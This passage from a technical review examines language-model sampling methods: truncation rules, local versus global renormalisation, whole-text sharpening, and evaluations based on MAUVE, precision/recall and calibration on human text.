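where $\eta$ is the threshold that makes the probabilities sum to one. For three tokens with logits of 3, 2 and 0 and $\lambda=2$, the threshold is 1.5 and the probabilities are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The softmax at the same $\lambda$ gives 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. The slope of the entropy penalty becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero, so it always pays to leave a token a little. The slope of the squared penalty stays finite, and a low enough logit is not worth any probability at all.

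The template is useful for designing new sampling rules. Ji and colleagues designed one for systems that draw several answers to the same question. It rewards a token for appearing at least once in $K$ draws and penalises departures from the model's distribution. On a set of competition problems at a temperature of 0.9, it raised the accuracy of the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 53.0% to 71.6%, while top-k reached 56.2%. *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to weighted sums of penalties. Its software lets users choose the kept set by top-k, top-p, min-p, eta or locally typical sampling.

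A framework that fits all these rules doesn't show which is right. Every sampling distribution $R$ solves some optimisation problem, because $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R)$ is smallest when $Q=R$. *Decoding Game* warns that one can easily design a distance under which top-k is the best sparse approximation, but that this doesn't explain why anyone should want sparsity. The game comes closest to explaining this, because a writer who had never heard of truncation could still want text that is probable when the true distribution is uncertain. The penalty per token explains why someone who wants few tokens should keep the most probable ones. The general template mostly redescribes top-k and top-p.

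### What rescaling does to whole texts

All three theories choose one token at a time. But rescaling at every step also changes how probable whole texts are relative to one another. After truncation, a text that contains no cut tokens has the probability

$$P_{\text{trunc}}(x)=\frac{P(x)}{\prod_t Z_t}$$

where $Z_t$ is the retained mass at step $t$. If $Z_t$ were the same in every context, all texts of the same length would gain equally. In practice it varies.

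*Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies* (Kempton and Burrell, 2025) illustrates this with a sampler that adds two words to "The cat sat on", keeping two candidate words at each step. The first word can be "a", with probability 0.1, or "the", with probability 0.3. The two candidates kept after "a" each have probability 0.1, and those kept after "the" have probabilities 0.6 and 0.2.

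| Continuation | Model | Rescaled at each step | Rescaled once |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" + "fence" | 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.038 |
| "a" + other kept word | 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.038 |
| "the" + likelier word | 0.18 | 0.563 | 0.692 |
| "the" + less likely word | 0.06 | 0.188 | 0.231 |

The model gives the most likely continuation 18 times the probability of "a fence", but step-by-step rescaling reduces that ratio to 4.5. The words kept after "a" had 20% of the probability, so rescaling multiplied their probabilities by 5, while the words kept after "the" had 80% and were multiplied by only 1.25. Researchers call this step-by-step version local rescaling. It raises the relative probability of texts that pass through contexts where the rule cuts a lot, and can even reverse which of two texts is more probable.

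The last column shows global rescaling, which divides the probability of every permitted text by the total probability of all permitted texts, here 0.26, and so preserves the model's ratios between them. Drawing whole texts from the model and discarding any that contain a cut token gives the same distribution, but is impractically slow for long texts. In the earlier toy example, only about one 100-token text in 1,400 would be kept.

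To measure the distortion, Kempton and Burrell generated 1,000 pairs of 100-token texts with Meta's Llama 2 7B base model and calculated how much local rescaling changed the ratio between the two texts' probabilities. They chose settings so that each rule did about the same amount of rescaling on average. The median change was a factor of 26 for top-k with $k=50$ and 2.6 for top-p with $p=0.88$. With much stricter settings, it was about 18,000 for top-k and 98 for top-p.

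Top-p distorts less because it always retains at least $p$ of the probability mass, which limits the renormalisation factor at each step to $1/p$. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for texts of up to $T$ tokens, the KL divergence between the local and global versions of top-p is at most $T\log(1/p)$ in either direction. It also proves that for some models the divergence grows in proportion to the maximum length.

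### Whether the distortion does harm

Kempton and Burrell call the distortion "a fundamental defect". Their argument starts from what local truncation maximises. Among all distributions over the permitted texts, it is the one with the highest value of

$$H(Q)+\mathbb{E}_Q\left[\log P(x)\right]+\mathbb{E}_Q\left[\sum_t\log\frac{1}{Z_t}\right]$$

They treat the first term, entropy, as a measure of diversity and the second, the model's log-probability, as a measure of quality. The third term rewards texts for passing through contexts where the rule cuts a lot, which is not a sensible aim for a sampler. Global rescaling maximises only the first two terms.

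They also tested this on 15-token texts that continued the word "The", generating 30 at each of many settings. At equal entropy, global top-k and top-p produced texts with a higher log-probability than the local versions did. Four other models from the Llama and Pythia families gave the same result. This is unsurprising, because global rescaling is optimal by these two measures.

Gareev and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They generated texts of up to 512 tokens with four Pythia models, starting from no prompt, and compared them with human web text using MAUVE. Since discarding texts would take too long, they approximated global rescaling with a Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. It starts with a locally rescaled text, proposes another, and accepts the replacement with a probability of

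$$\min\left(1,\;\frac{\prod_t Z_t(\text{new text})}{\prod_t Z_t(\text{current text})}\right)$$

After 500 proposals, the algorithm outputs the current text. Gareev and colleagues repeated this 200 times per setting, and the scores had stabilised well before 500 proposals. The results for the largest model, with 2.8 billion parameters, were typical:

| Setting | MAUVE, local | MAUVE, global |
|---|---|---|
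| Top-k, k = 100 | 0.377 | 0.061 |
| Top-k, k = 5,000 | 0.539 | 0.374 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.507 | 0.110 |
| Top-p, p = 0.99 | 0.561 | 0.278 |
| No truncation | 0.587 | 0.534 |

Without truncation the two methods are identical, so the difference in the last row is noise. Most of the other gaps are far larger. The global texts were often disjointed, with stray symbols and fragments of code, and they were more similar to one another. Gareev and colleagues suggest that the distortion is an important reason why local truncation works. However, there is little support in the table for truncation itself, since no truncated setting scored higher than the untruncated model.

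Kempton and Burrell argue that the two sets of results are compatible and appear to conflict mainly because of text length. In the acceptance formula, every additional token multiplies the product by a number no greater than one, so the algorithm favours short texts. If the retained mass is 0.93 per token, the product is about 1,400 times larger for a text that is 100 tokens shorter. At some settings the global texts were nearly four times shorter than the local ones. Kempton and Burrell avoided this problem by fixing the length.

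The studies also matched the two versions differently. Gareev and colleagues used the same $k$ or $p$ for both, which makes the global version less varied. MAUVE penalises a lack of variety as well as poor text, so part of the gap may reflect stricter truncation. Kempton and Burrell compared the versions at equal entropy.

Length and strictness probably do not explain everything. Gareev and colleagues point out that repetitive loops have a high retained mass, because each next token has a probability close to 1. Global rescaling therefore keeps loops but discards nearly all ordinary text. Suppose one ancestral sample in 1,000 is a 100-token loop that is always kept, and one ordinary text in 1,400 is kept. Loops would then make up about 58% of the remaining texts. Local rescaling counteracts this by favouring less predictable contexts. Fixing the length would not remove the effect, and a test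 with 15-token texts would hardly detect it. Kempton and Burrell's measure of quality would count the increase in loops as an improvement, because loops have a high log-probability.

So the differences in measures and settings explain why each study got its result, but neither study used human raters, so neither shows which version readers would prefer. A fair test would compare long texts of equal length and diversity. Some evidence suggests that the choice matters less in other settings. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, studied models tuned to human preferences and found that local rules approximated global ones closely enough to control the balance between a text's probability and its score from a model of those preferences.

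### Sharpening whole texts

Temperature has a global version too. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, raise the probability of each complete text to a power $\alpha$ and rescale once, so that a text twice as probable as another becomes $2^\alpha$ times as probable. Lowering the temperature to $1/\alpha$ applies the same power to each token separately. The two procedures weight the next token $v$ differently:

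$$\text{whole text: }\sum_{y}P(v,y)^\alpha\qquad\text{token by token: }\Big(\sum_{y}P(v,y)\Big)^\alpha$$

where $y$ runs over everything that could follow. The token-by-token version looks only at the total probability of what follows, while the whole-text version favours a token that leads to a few very probable texts.

*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) illustrates the difference with a model that can start solving a problem by guessing, with probability 0.6, or by planning, with probability 0.4. At a temperature of 0.25, the probability of guessing rises to 0.84. If planning leads to one certain answer and guessing to four equally likely ones, the complete planned text has a probability of 0.4 and each complete guess 0.15. Sharpening the probabilities of whole texts with $\alpha=4$ then raises the probability of planning to 0.93. Zhang and colleagues had already proved that, for some distributions,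 no choice of temperatures can reproduce whole-text sharpening, even with a different temperature at each step.

Exact sampling is again infeasible, so Karan and Du repeatedly pick a random position in a draft, rewrite everything after it, and accept or reject the new version by comparing the sharpened probabilities. This took about nine times as many tokens as ordinary generation. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and $\alpha=4$, the percentages of correct answers were:

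| Method | Competition mathematics | Programming | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Whole-text sharpening | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Removing the effect of step-by-step rescaling helped on these tasks, but ordinary low temperature provided most of the improvement. In mathematics, low temperature accounted for 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained.

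This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues' experiment, in which readers rated whole-text sharpening below every token-level method at the same entropy, but the tasks were very different. Mathematics problems have correct answers, and a good enough model's more probable solutions are more often right, whereas a news story has no correct continuation and the most probable ones are often repetitive. Karan and Du note that maximising probability is not necessarily best even in mathematics, where an intermediate power gave the highest accuracy. When another model judged responses to general requests for help, whole-text sharpening clearly beat low temperature with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, but narrowly lost to it with Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft.

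## Precision and recall measured before and after truncation

A text generator can fail by writing things that people would not write, or by being unable to write things that they would. Researchers who evaluate image generators call success on the first count precision and success on the second recall. Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*, applied both terms to language models. With $P^*$ for the true distribution and $Q$ for the distribution of the sampler's output, the definitions are

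$$\text{precision}=Q(\text{support of }P^*),\qquad \text{recall}=P^*(\text{support of }Q)$$

Precision is the chance that a generated text is one people could have written, and recall is the chance that the sampler could have produced a given human text. Hewitt and colleagues defined a truncation error with two sums, which are the losses of recall and precision at a single step.

*On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters* (Meister et al., 2023) is the most direct study of why truncation improves text for readers but worsens perplexity. Meister and colleagues hypothesise that truncation raises precision but lowers recall. Training minimises forward cross-entropy, which heavily penalises missing words, so it should produce models with high recall and imperfect precision. They argue that precision matters more to users of a text generator, because one bad output can leave a lasting poor impression,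 while hardly anyone notices that a program cannot write a particular sentence, especially if it can write the same sentence with an interchangeable word. On this account, perplexity worsens because it measures recall, which truncation lowers.

### The test of the hypothesis

The support-based definitions are of little use for real models because nobody knows the true support, and every untruncated softmax model has a recall of exactly 1. Meister and colleagues therefore used measures that account for how much probability each token has. They used forward cross-entropy as a proxy for recall, reverse cross-entropy for precision, and total variation distance and the Jensen–Shannon divergence for a balance of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their even mixture, so it stays finite when one of them contains zeros.

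Meister and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and a small version of GPT-Neo, a similar open model. They applied temperature, top-k, top-p, eta and locally typical sampling to each model over a wide range of settings. They ran the models over human text from WebText, a collection of web pages, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. At each position they compared the altered distribution with a reference, and they averaged the results.

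Since the true distribution is unknown, they used two substitutes. The first was the distribution predicted by GPT-J, which has about 50 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small and much better perplexity. The second gave a probability of 1 to the token that came next in the human text. To evaluate whole texts, they also generated 1,000 continuations for each setting, up to a total length of 512 tokens, and computed MAUVE scores with five random seeds.

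As the truncation rules became stricter, forward cross-entropy generally rose and reverse cross-entropy fell. This happened with both references and on both datasets, and a smaller floor under the zero probabilities made almost no difference. The highest MAUVE scores came at intermediate settings, where neither cross-entropy was at its lowest. Meister and colleagues concluded that truncation trades recall for precision and that good text needs a balance of the two.

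These two trends would appear even if the model were perfect and had no precision to gain. The following table takes the seven-token toy distribution as both the model's and the true one, with a floor of 0.000001 for the forward cross-entropy:

| Measure | No truncation | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward cross-entropy | 1.37 | 2.02 | 6.91 |
| Reverse cross-entropy | 1.37 | 1.20 | 0.69 |
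| Reverse KL divergence | 0 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| Total variation distance | 0 | 0.07 | 0.50 |

Precision is 1 in every column, because every token is valid. Reverse cross-entropy still falls because truncation makes the samples less varied, which also lowers the perplexity of generated text. A fall in reverse cross-entropy is therefore weak evidence that truncation has removed mistakes.

Reverse KL divergence is a stricter test, because it subtracts the entropy of the sampler's distribution from reverse cross-entropy and is lowest when the two distributions match. In the experiment, reverse cross-entropy fell as truncation became stronger, but reverse KL rose, as did total variation distance from GPT-J. Meister and colleagues attribute the rise in reverse KL to the falling entropy of the truncated distributions. They chose reverse cross-entropy as their main measure of precision because they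 considered the sampler's entropy irrelevant to precision.

The rise in reverse KL also limits how large the model's errors in the tail can be, relative to GPT-J. Let $P$ be the model's distribution, $R$ the reference and $Z$ the retained mass. Cutting and rescaling lowers the reverse KL divergence only if

$$\underset{\text{cut tokens}}{\text{average}}\log\frac{P}{R}\;-\;\underset{\text{kept tokens}}{\text{average}}\log\frac{P}{R}\;>\;\frac{-\log Z}{1-Z}$$

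where the averages weight each token by its probability under the model. The right-hand side is slightly above 1 for light truncation. The model must therefore overestimate the cut tokens by a typical factor of more than $e$, about 2.7, compared with the kept ones. If the divergence rises, the overestimate is smaller than that.

GPT-J is a questionable reference for the tail, however, because it is also a softmax model trained with cross-entropy. It may overestimate the same tokens, and the comparison would miss any error that the models share. Meister and colleagues found the same trends with GPT-2 XL and a larger GPT-Neo as references, but those models have the same weakness. The token-level measures also use only human-written contexts, so they cannot show what happens after a sampler has produced something odd.

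### Why total variation fell against the observed token

With the observed token as the reference, total variation distance generally fell as truncation became stronger, the opposite of its trend with GPT-J. Meister and colleagues wrote that this result had no clear explanation, but it follows from the definition. They define the distance as the sum of the absolute differences, without the usual factor of one half. If the observed token is $y$, the distance is

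$$\left(1-Q(y)\right)+\sum_{v\ne y}Q(v)=2\left(1-Q(y)\right)$$

The score depends only on the probability of the observed token. Over many examples of the same context, the average of that probability is

$$\sum_v P^*(v)\,Q(v)$$

which is highest when $Q$ always chooses the most likely token. With the toy distribution as the true one, a perfect model scores 1.33 without truncation, 1.29 with top-p at $p=0.9$ and 1.00 with greedy decoding. The distance from the observed token falls while the distance from the true distribution grows.

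Reverse cross-entropy against the observed token has the same flaw. With a floor of 0.000001, it is approximately

$$13.8\left(1-Q(y)\right)$$

plus a small constant, so it ranks the settings exactly as total variation does. The paper's own results confirm this. With the observed token as the reference, the two measures have identical correlations with MAUVE for all three models. Neither can show that truncation brings a model closer to the true distribution.

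### How MAUVE compares whole texts

Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) designed the *MAUVE* score to reflect both kinds of failure. They generated 5,000 texts with each model, then used GPT-2 Large to convert every human and generated text into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for similar texts. They grouped all the embeddings into 500 clusters. The fractions of human texts that fall in each cluster form a distribution $P$, and the same fractions for generated texts form $Q$.

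MAUVE compares each of these distributions with mixtures of the two:

$$R_\lambda=\lambda P+(1-\lambda)Q$$

For every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, it plots a point with the coordinates

$$\left(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|R_\lambda)},\;e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|R_\lambda)}\right)$$

The first coordinate falls when the model produces text unlike human text, and the second falls when it fails to produce some of the kinds of text humans write. MAUVE is the area under the resulting curve. It lies between 0 and 1, and equals 1 only if the two distributions over clusters are identical. The constant $c$, which Pillutla and colleagues set to 5, changes the size of the scores but not their order.

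The mixture keeps the score finite after truncation. Because $R_\lambda$ gives weight $\lambda$ to the human distribution, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|R_\lambda)$ can never exceed $\log(1/\lambda)$. If a sampler never produces text from a cluster that holds 1% of human texts, ordinary KL divergence is infinite, but at $\lambda=0.5$ the omission adds only 0.007.

The average of the two divergences at $\lambda=0.5$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the cluster distributions. Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* that several summaries of this kind ranked models and samplers identically. The choice of embedding mattered much more. Embeddings from most language models worked, while methods that compared strings of characters or words directly did not detect known differences in quality.

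### What MAUVE says about truncation

For GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, the 2021 paper reports scores that display the whole puzzle:

| Measure | Greedy decoding | Ancestral sampling | Nucleus sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed held-out perplexity (lower is better) | 497 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Token-level Jensen–Shannon divergence (lower is better) | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| MAUVE (higher is better) | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
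| Human preference (higher is better) | – | 9.0 | 15.7 |

Nucleus sampling worsened perplexity but improved MAUVE and human preference. Greedy decoding scored best on token-level Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each prediction with the observed token, but had by far the worst MAUVE score. Like total variation against the observed token, this divergence favors guessing the most likely token.

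Truncation helped the smallest model much more. GPT-2 Small scored 0.589 with ancestral sampling and 0.878 with nucleus sampling. With truncation it nearly matched untruncated GPT-2 XL (0.882), which has more than ten times as many parameters.

Truncation counted for less in human judgments than in MAUVE scores. Pillutla and colleagues collected pairwise preferences for eight combinations of model and sampler and converted them to scores on a single scale. The resulting ranking was close to MAUVE's, with a rank correlation of 0.952, but the order of GPT-2 XL without truncation and GPT-2 Medium with nucleus sampling was reversed. The smaller, truncated model had the higher MAUVE score, 0.915 to 0.882, while people preferred the larger, untruncated one, 9.0 to −3.4.

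With nucleus sampling, moving from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 XL raised the human score by 31.6 points, while adding nucleus sampling to GPT-2 XL raised it by 6.7. On MAUVE the two gains were almost equal, at 0.062 and 0.058. The scales are not directly comparable, but truncation seems to account for more of the improvement on MAUVE than in human ratings.

### Which token-level measures agree with MAUVE

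Meister and colleagues calculated how well each token-level measure predicted MAUVE across their settings. A negative correlation means that settings closer to the reference tended to have higher MAUVE scores. The results for GPT-2 Small were:

| Measure | GPT-J as reference | Observed token as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL divergence | −0.77 | −0.26 |
| Total variation distance | −0.73 | −0.18 |
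| Forward cross-entropy | −0.44 | −0.48 |
| Forward KL divergence | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Reverse cross-entropy | −0.11 | −0.18 |

Reverse cross-entropy, the paper's main measure of precision, hardly correlated with MAUVE when GPT-J was the reference (0.08 for GPT-Neo and 0.01 for GPT-2 Large). This does not rule out a benefit from precision, because rank correlation is poor at detecting a relationship that rises and then falls. MAUVE is highest at intermediate settings, while reverse cross-entropy keeps falling as truncation rules become stricter.

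Reverse KL and total variation did much better, and Meister and colleagues suggest using reverse KL to choose a sampler's settings because it requires no generated text and so takes less computation. But both measures rise as truncation becomes stronger, so choosing the settings with the lowest value would favour little or no truncation, while MAUVE was highest with some truncation. The two measures' strong correlations probably come from settings so far from the original distribution that they score badly on every measure.

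Forward cross-entropy measured against the observed token is the logarithm of smoothed held-out perplexity. Measured this way, it predicted MAUVE better than any precision measure, with correlations of −0.48 for GPT-2 Small and −0.61 for GPT-2 Large. Lower perplexity therefore went with better MAUVE scores over a wide range of settings. The main exception is light truncation, which raises both perplexity and MAUVE.

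### What loss of variety MAUVE can detect

MAUVE can detect that kinds of text are missing, but its single score doesn't show whether the problem is missing text or added text. Le Bronnec and colleagues tested this with a reference set of news articles about world affairs and sport. One test set contained only world affairs, and another contained equal numbers of articles about world affairs, sport, business and science. Their MAUVE scores were almost identical, although the first set lacked variety because it had no sport and the second included irrelevant articles about business and science.

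This follows because swapping the human and generated texts leaves the score unchanged. In the first set, half of the reference has no counterpart among the test articles, and in the second, half of the test articles have no counterpart in the reference. If each topic formed its own cluster, the two scores would be exactly equal.

The full curve contains more information than the area under it. With a small version of Grover, a model that writes news articles, Pillutla and colleagues found that nucleus sampling produced slightly less text that was unlike human writing than ancestral sampling did, but it also covered less of the range of human writing. This is the trade-off that Meister and colleagues proposed, measured on whole texts instead of tokens.

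Lost variety within a cluster is harder to detect because MAUVE counts how many texts fall in each of the 500 clusters but doesn't measure how much those texts differ. If the clusters were fixed in advance, a program that stored one text per cluster could score a perfect 1 by returning each text as often as human writing falls in its cluster. Removing rare words lowers the score only if it moves enough texts into different clusters. A sampler could therefore lose much of a writer's vocabulary with little effect on MAUVE, although someone who read many of its texts might notice.

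MAUVE still detects some statistical differences. Across several models and samplers for news, its ranking had a correlation of 0.956 with a trained classifier's error rate in telling generated articles from human ones.

### Separate estimates of precision and recall

Le Bronnec and colleagues estimate precision and recall separately. They embed 4,000 human and 4,000 generated texts, then draw a ball around each embedding just large enough to reach its fourth-nearest neighbour in the same set. Precision is the share of generated texts that fall inside a ball around some human text. Recall is the share of human texts that fall inside a ball around some generated text. On generated Wikipedia biographies, recall correlated with measures of varied wording, but precision did not. MAUVE correlated with precision.

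Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, used almost the same method to measure top-p directly. They compared stories from a fine-tuned model with human stories, using 2,000 texts for each estimate:

| Sampling rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestral sampling | 0.848 | 0.086 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.805 | 0.058 |
| Top-p, p = 0.8 | 0.886 | 0.033 |
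| Top-p, p = 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.001 |
| Top-p, p = 0.1 | 0.997 | 0.001 |

Verine and colleagues conclude that top-p increases precision while lowering recall. That holds for the three stricter settings, but $p=0.9$ lowered both. The fall in precision may be noise, since precision varied with a standard deviation of about 0.02 in the earlier study by Le Bronnec and colleagues when they redrew both sets of texts. Still, the table provides no evidence that light truncation, the kind that readers prefer and that scores well on MAUVE, improves precision. At $p=0.8$, precision rose by 0.038 and recall fell by more than 60%.

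The first row also fits poorly with the idea that training produces models with high recall and low precision, because ancestral sampling already had high precision and covered less than a tenth of the human stories. These estimates measure something different from the formal definitions, under which the same untruncated model has a recall of 1. An embedding summarises a whole story, so a story with one absurd word may still lie close to human ones and count as precise. This precision estimate would therefore miss the rare mistakes that truncation is supposed to prevent.

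Verine and colleagues also studied temperature, which can raise precision without setting any probability to zero. In their simplified model, a context has $K$ equally likely valid tokens out of a vocabulary of $|V|$, and the language model gives a total probability of $e$ to the invalid tokens, spread evenly. At temperature $T$, the probability of drawing a valid token is

$$\frac{(1-e)^{1/T}}{(1-e)^{1/T}+\left(\frac{|V|}{K}-1\right)^{1-1/T}e^{1/T}}$$

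If 50 tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000 are valid and the chance of sampling an invalid one is one in 1,000, lowering the temperature to 0.7 reduces that chance to about one in 370,000. Raising the temperature to 2 increases it to one in two.

Raising the temperature does not reliably improve recall. It makes neglected valid tokens more likely, but it also moves probability to the far more numerous invalid ones. When Verine and colleagues raised it for story writing and competitive programming, recall improved little or not at all before it fell. They found that changing the training loss could raise recall much further. On the story task, one of their losses increased a one-billion-parameter model's recall under ancestral sampling from 8.9% to 12.6%, while precision barely changed, from 81.4% to 81.3%.

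## Whether the tail is overestimated: tests on human text and artificial languages

Holtzman and colleagues defended nucleus sampling by arguing that models give the tail too much total probability. Later papers often say only that the tail is unreliable, which can mean three things. The tail may have too much probability in total (excess), so ancestral sampling picks unlikely words more often than people do. The total may be right, but nonsense may get some of the probability that good rare words should have (misplacement). Or the tail may be accurate after human text and become inaccurate only when the model continues from its own mistakes (drift).

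Truncation can be useful even when the model doesn't overestimate the tail's total probability. Suppose people choose tail words 8.8% of the time and the model also gives the tail a total probability of 8.8%, but half of that goes to nonsense and each good tail word gets half its true probability. Ancestral sampling would then produce nonsense about once in 23 tokens, while held-out perplexity would be only about 6% above its ideal value. Cutting the whole tail would remove all the nonsense, but also the good rare words.

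### How often people choose tail words

Human text allows a direct test for excess. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, ran five open models over human-written fiction, news and Wikipedia articles. The models were GPT-2 XL and four newer ones with 7 to 11 billion parameters. For each truncation rule, they counted the human tokens that fell outside the kept set, and they called this share the exclusion rate. With $Z$ for the retained mass, the expected result is

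$$\text{exclusion rate}-(1-\text{average }Z)=\text{average of }\left[P^*(\text{cut tokens})-P(\text{cut tokens})\right]$$

We can measure everything on the left, even though we don't know the true distribution $P^*$. If models gave the tail too much total probability, the difference would be negative.

| Rule | Average tokens kept | Probability cut | Human tokens cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 10 | 18% | 18.8% |
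| Top-k, k = 50 | 50 | 8% | 8.1% |
| Top-p, p = 0.6 | 7 | 28% | 29.6% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 86 | 8% | 8.8% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 211 | 4% | 4.7% |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.0009 | 44 | 6% | 6.7% |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.0003 | 91 | 4% | 4.2% |
| Eta, ε = 0.0009 | 89 | 5% | 5.3% |
| Locally typical, τ = 0.2 | 8 | 54% | 54.9% |

Top-p with $p=0.9$ cut 8% of the models' probability and 8.8% of human tokens, while top-k with $k=10$ cut 18% and 18.8%. People thus chose the cut tokens about as often as the models predicted, and the small differences all suggest that the models slightly underestimated the tail.

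These figures also help explain why ancestral samples have a higher perplexity than human text. For GPT-2 Large, evenly spread garbage would have to make up about 5% of the output to account for the gap. For GPT-2 XL, the next size up, top-p with $p=0.9$ cut 9.2% of human tokens. The rule never cuts more than 10% of the model's probability, so the model gave the tail at most 0.8 percentage points more probability than the tail's share of human tokens. If the model were otherwise perfect, garbage in the tail could make up no more than about 0.9% of its output, far below the 5% required. Most of the gap must therefore come from misplacement or drift.

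Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that the match between averages neither shows that the models are calibrated nor rules out model error. The comparison is also too coarse to detect a small excess, because a garbage share of 0.1%, though harmful, would change these percentages by only a tenth of a point.

### Which human words truncation cuts

About three quarters of the human tokens were among the model's five most likely, but 4 to 7%, depending on the kind of text, ranked below 100th. Garcés Arias and colleagues used three sizes of GPT-2 and 600 passages to examine which words truncation rules cut. Top-k with $k=10$ cut 42.4% of the tokens in content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs, names and numbers) but only 12.0% of those in function words such as "the" and "of". With $k=50$, it cut 24.4% of content-word tokens and 2.7% of function-word tokens. Adverbs, verbs and adjectives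 were cut most often, each losing more than half their tokens at $k=10$.

This imbalance is a drawback of truncation, but it is not evidence that the tail probabilities are wrong. Many content words can fit the same place in a sentence, so even a perfect model would give most of them low probabilities.

In all five models, epsilon and eta sampling, which both use a probability floor, each had a setting that cut fewer human tokens than top-p with $p=0.9$ while keeping fewer candidates on average. With Falcon2-11B, for example, epsilon sampling cut 6.2% of human tokens and kept 39 candidates per step, while top-p cut 10.1% and kept 53. Locally typical sampling did no better than top-p when both kept the same probability mass.

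The advantage of a floor follows from the finding that human choices track the model's probabilities. To retain as much probability as possible with a given average number of tokens, a rule should use the same cutoff in every context. Otherwise, it could swap a kept token for a more probable one that it had cut elsewhere, which would raise the retained probability without changing the count. Epsilon sampling uses a constant cutoff, while the cutoff under top-p varies with the context. However, a low exclusion rate does not measure the quality of the generated text, since ancestral sampling excludes no human words.

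### Whether nucleus sets cover what they should

An average over all contexts could hide excess in some of them. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger (2023), in *Conformal Nucleus Sampling*, checked for this by sorting contexts by the entropy of the model's prediction. They ran Meta's open OPT base models, ranging from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. For each of about 246,000 positions, they recorded how much probability a nucleus set would need to retain to include the human token.

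If a model is calibrated, a nucleus set with $p=0.9$ should contain the human token at least 90% of the time. Ravfogel and colleagues found that the sets fell short in every entropy group, so people chose tail words more often than the models predicted. The shortfall was largest at low entropy, where the models seemed most certain. The models were especially overconfident when the human token was a function word, because they concentrated their probability on a few function words while people used a wider range. Calibration was slightly worse in larger models.

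In these tests, the models gave the tail too little probability, and truncation reduced it further. Ravfogel and colleagues corrected this by choosing a larger $p$ for each entropy group, so that the kept set covered 90% of human choices. The correction made little difference to the generated text. When the 350-million-parameter model continued web text, the corrected rule had a MAUVE score of 0.933, compared with 0.920 for ordinary nucleus sampling, while another automatic score slightly favoured the ordinary rule.

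Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors*, found a smaller shortfall on web text. With a target of 90%, nucleus sets covered 89.1% of human tokens for a 350-million-parameter OPT model and 89.5% for a 1.3-billion-parameter one. When they grouped predictions by the size of the nucleus set, coverage in the worst group was 71% for the smaller model and zero for the larger. Such groups must have been rare, because the average shortfall, weighted by the number of predictions in each group, was only about one percentage point.

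### What calibration can miss

Some of these human texts were probably in the models' training data. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, reduced this problem by using web text collected in August 2026. They tested 45 public base models with up to 72 billion parameters. For the 23 models in the Pythia and Qwen families, the model's confidence in its most likely token differed from that token's accuracy by an average of 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points.

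They then tried to improve the predictions. One correction adjusted the probability of the top token and rescaled all the others in proportion. They fitted it on half of the texts and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. This correction never lowered a model's loss by more than 0.044%, so the models were already dividing probability almost correctly between the top token and everything else. Fitting a temperature lowered the loss by less than 0.05%. A model that generally gave the tail too much probability should have gained more from a temperature below 1.

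A model with gains this small can look almost perfectly calibrated and still give garbage enough probability to spoil many long texts. Tokens in the Pythia models' vocabulary averaged 4.7 bytes of text, so removing a garbage share of 0.1% would save about 0.0003 bits per byte. This is roughly what the top-token correction saved for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia.

The top-token correction also keeps the other tokens' probabilities in the same ratios, so it cannot detect errors in those ratios. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried more flexible corrections, including one that adjusted every token in the vocabulary separately. These still reduced the loss by less than 0.34%, and by only about 0.02% for the largest Qwen model. But none of the corrections used the text itself, so they could detect that a model overuses a word in general, but not that it gives the word too much probability in one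 sentence and too little in another.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that the remaining error can be large even when the gains are small. Their example is a model that ignores the context and always predicts each word's overall frequency. Such a model is perfectly calibrated, and its exclusion rate would match the probability cut by any truncation rule, yet its samples would be strings of unrelated words. Calibration on human text is therefore good evidence against a large excess but weak evidence against misplacement.

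### Many answers to the same context

Misplacement is hard to see because ordinary text records only one choice in each context. In the cloze task, psychologists collect more by asking many people to supply the next word. *Predict the Next Word* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) used 2,687 openings of English passages, with about 40 human answers each, and sampled 1,000 next words from GPT-2 Small for every opening. The average total variation distance between the model and the human answers was 0.64, compared with 0.42 between two groups split from the human answers.

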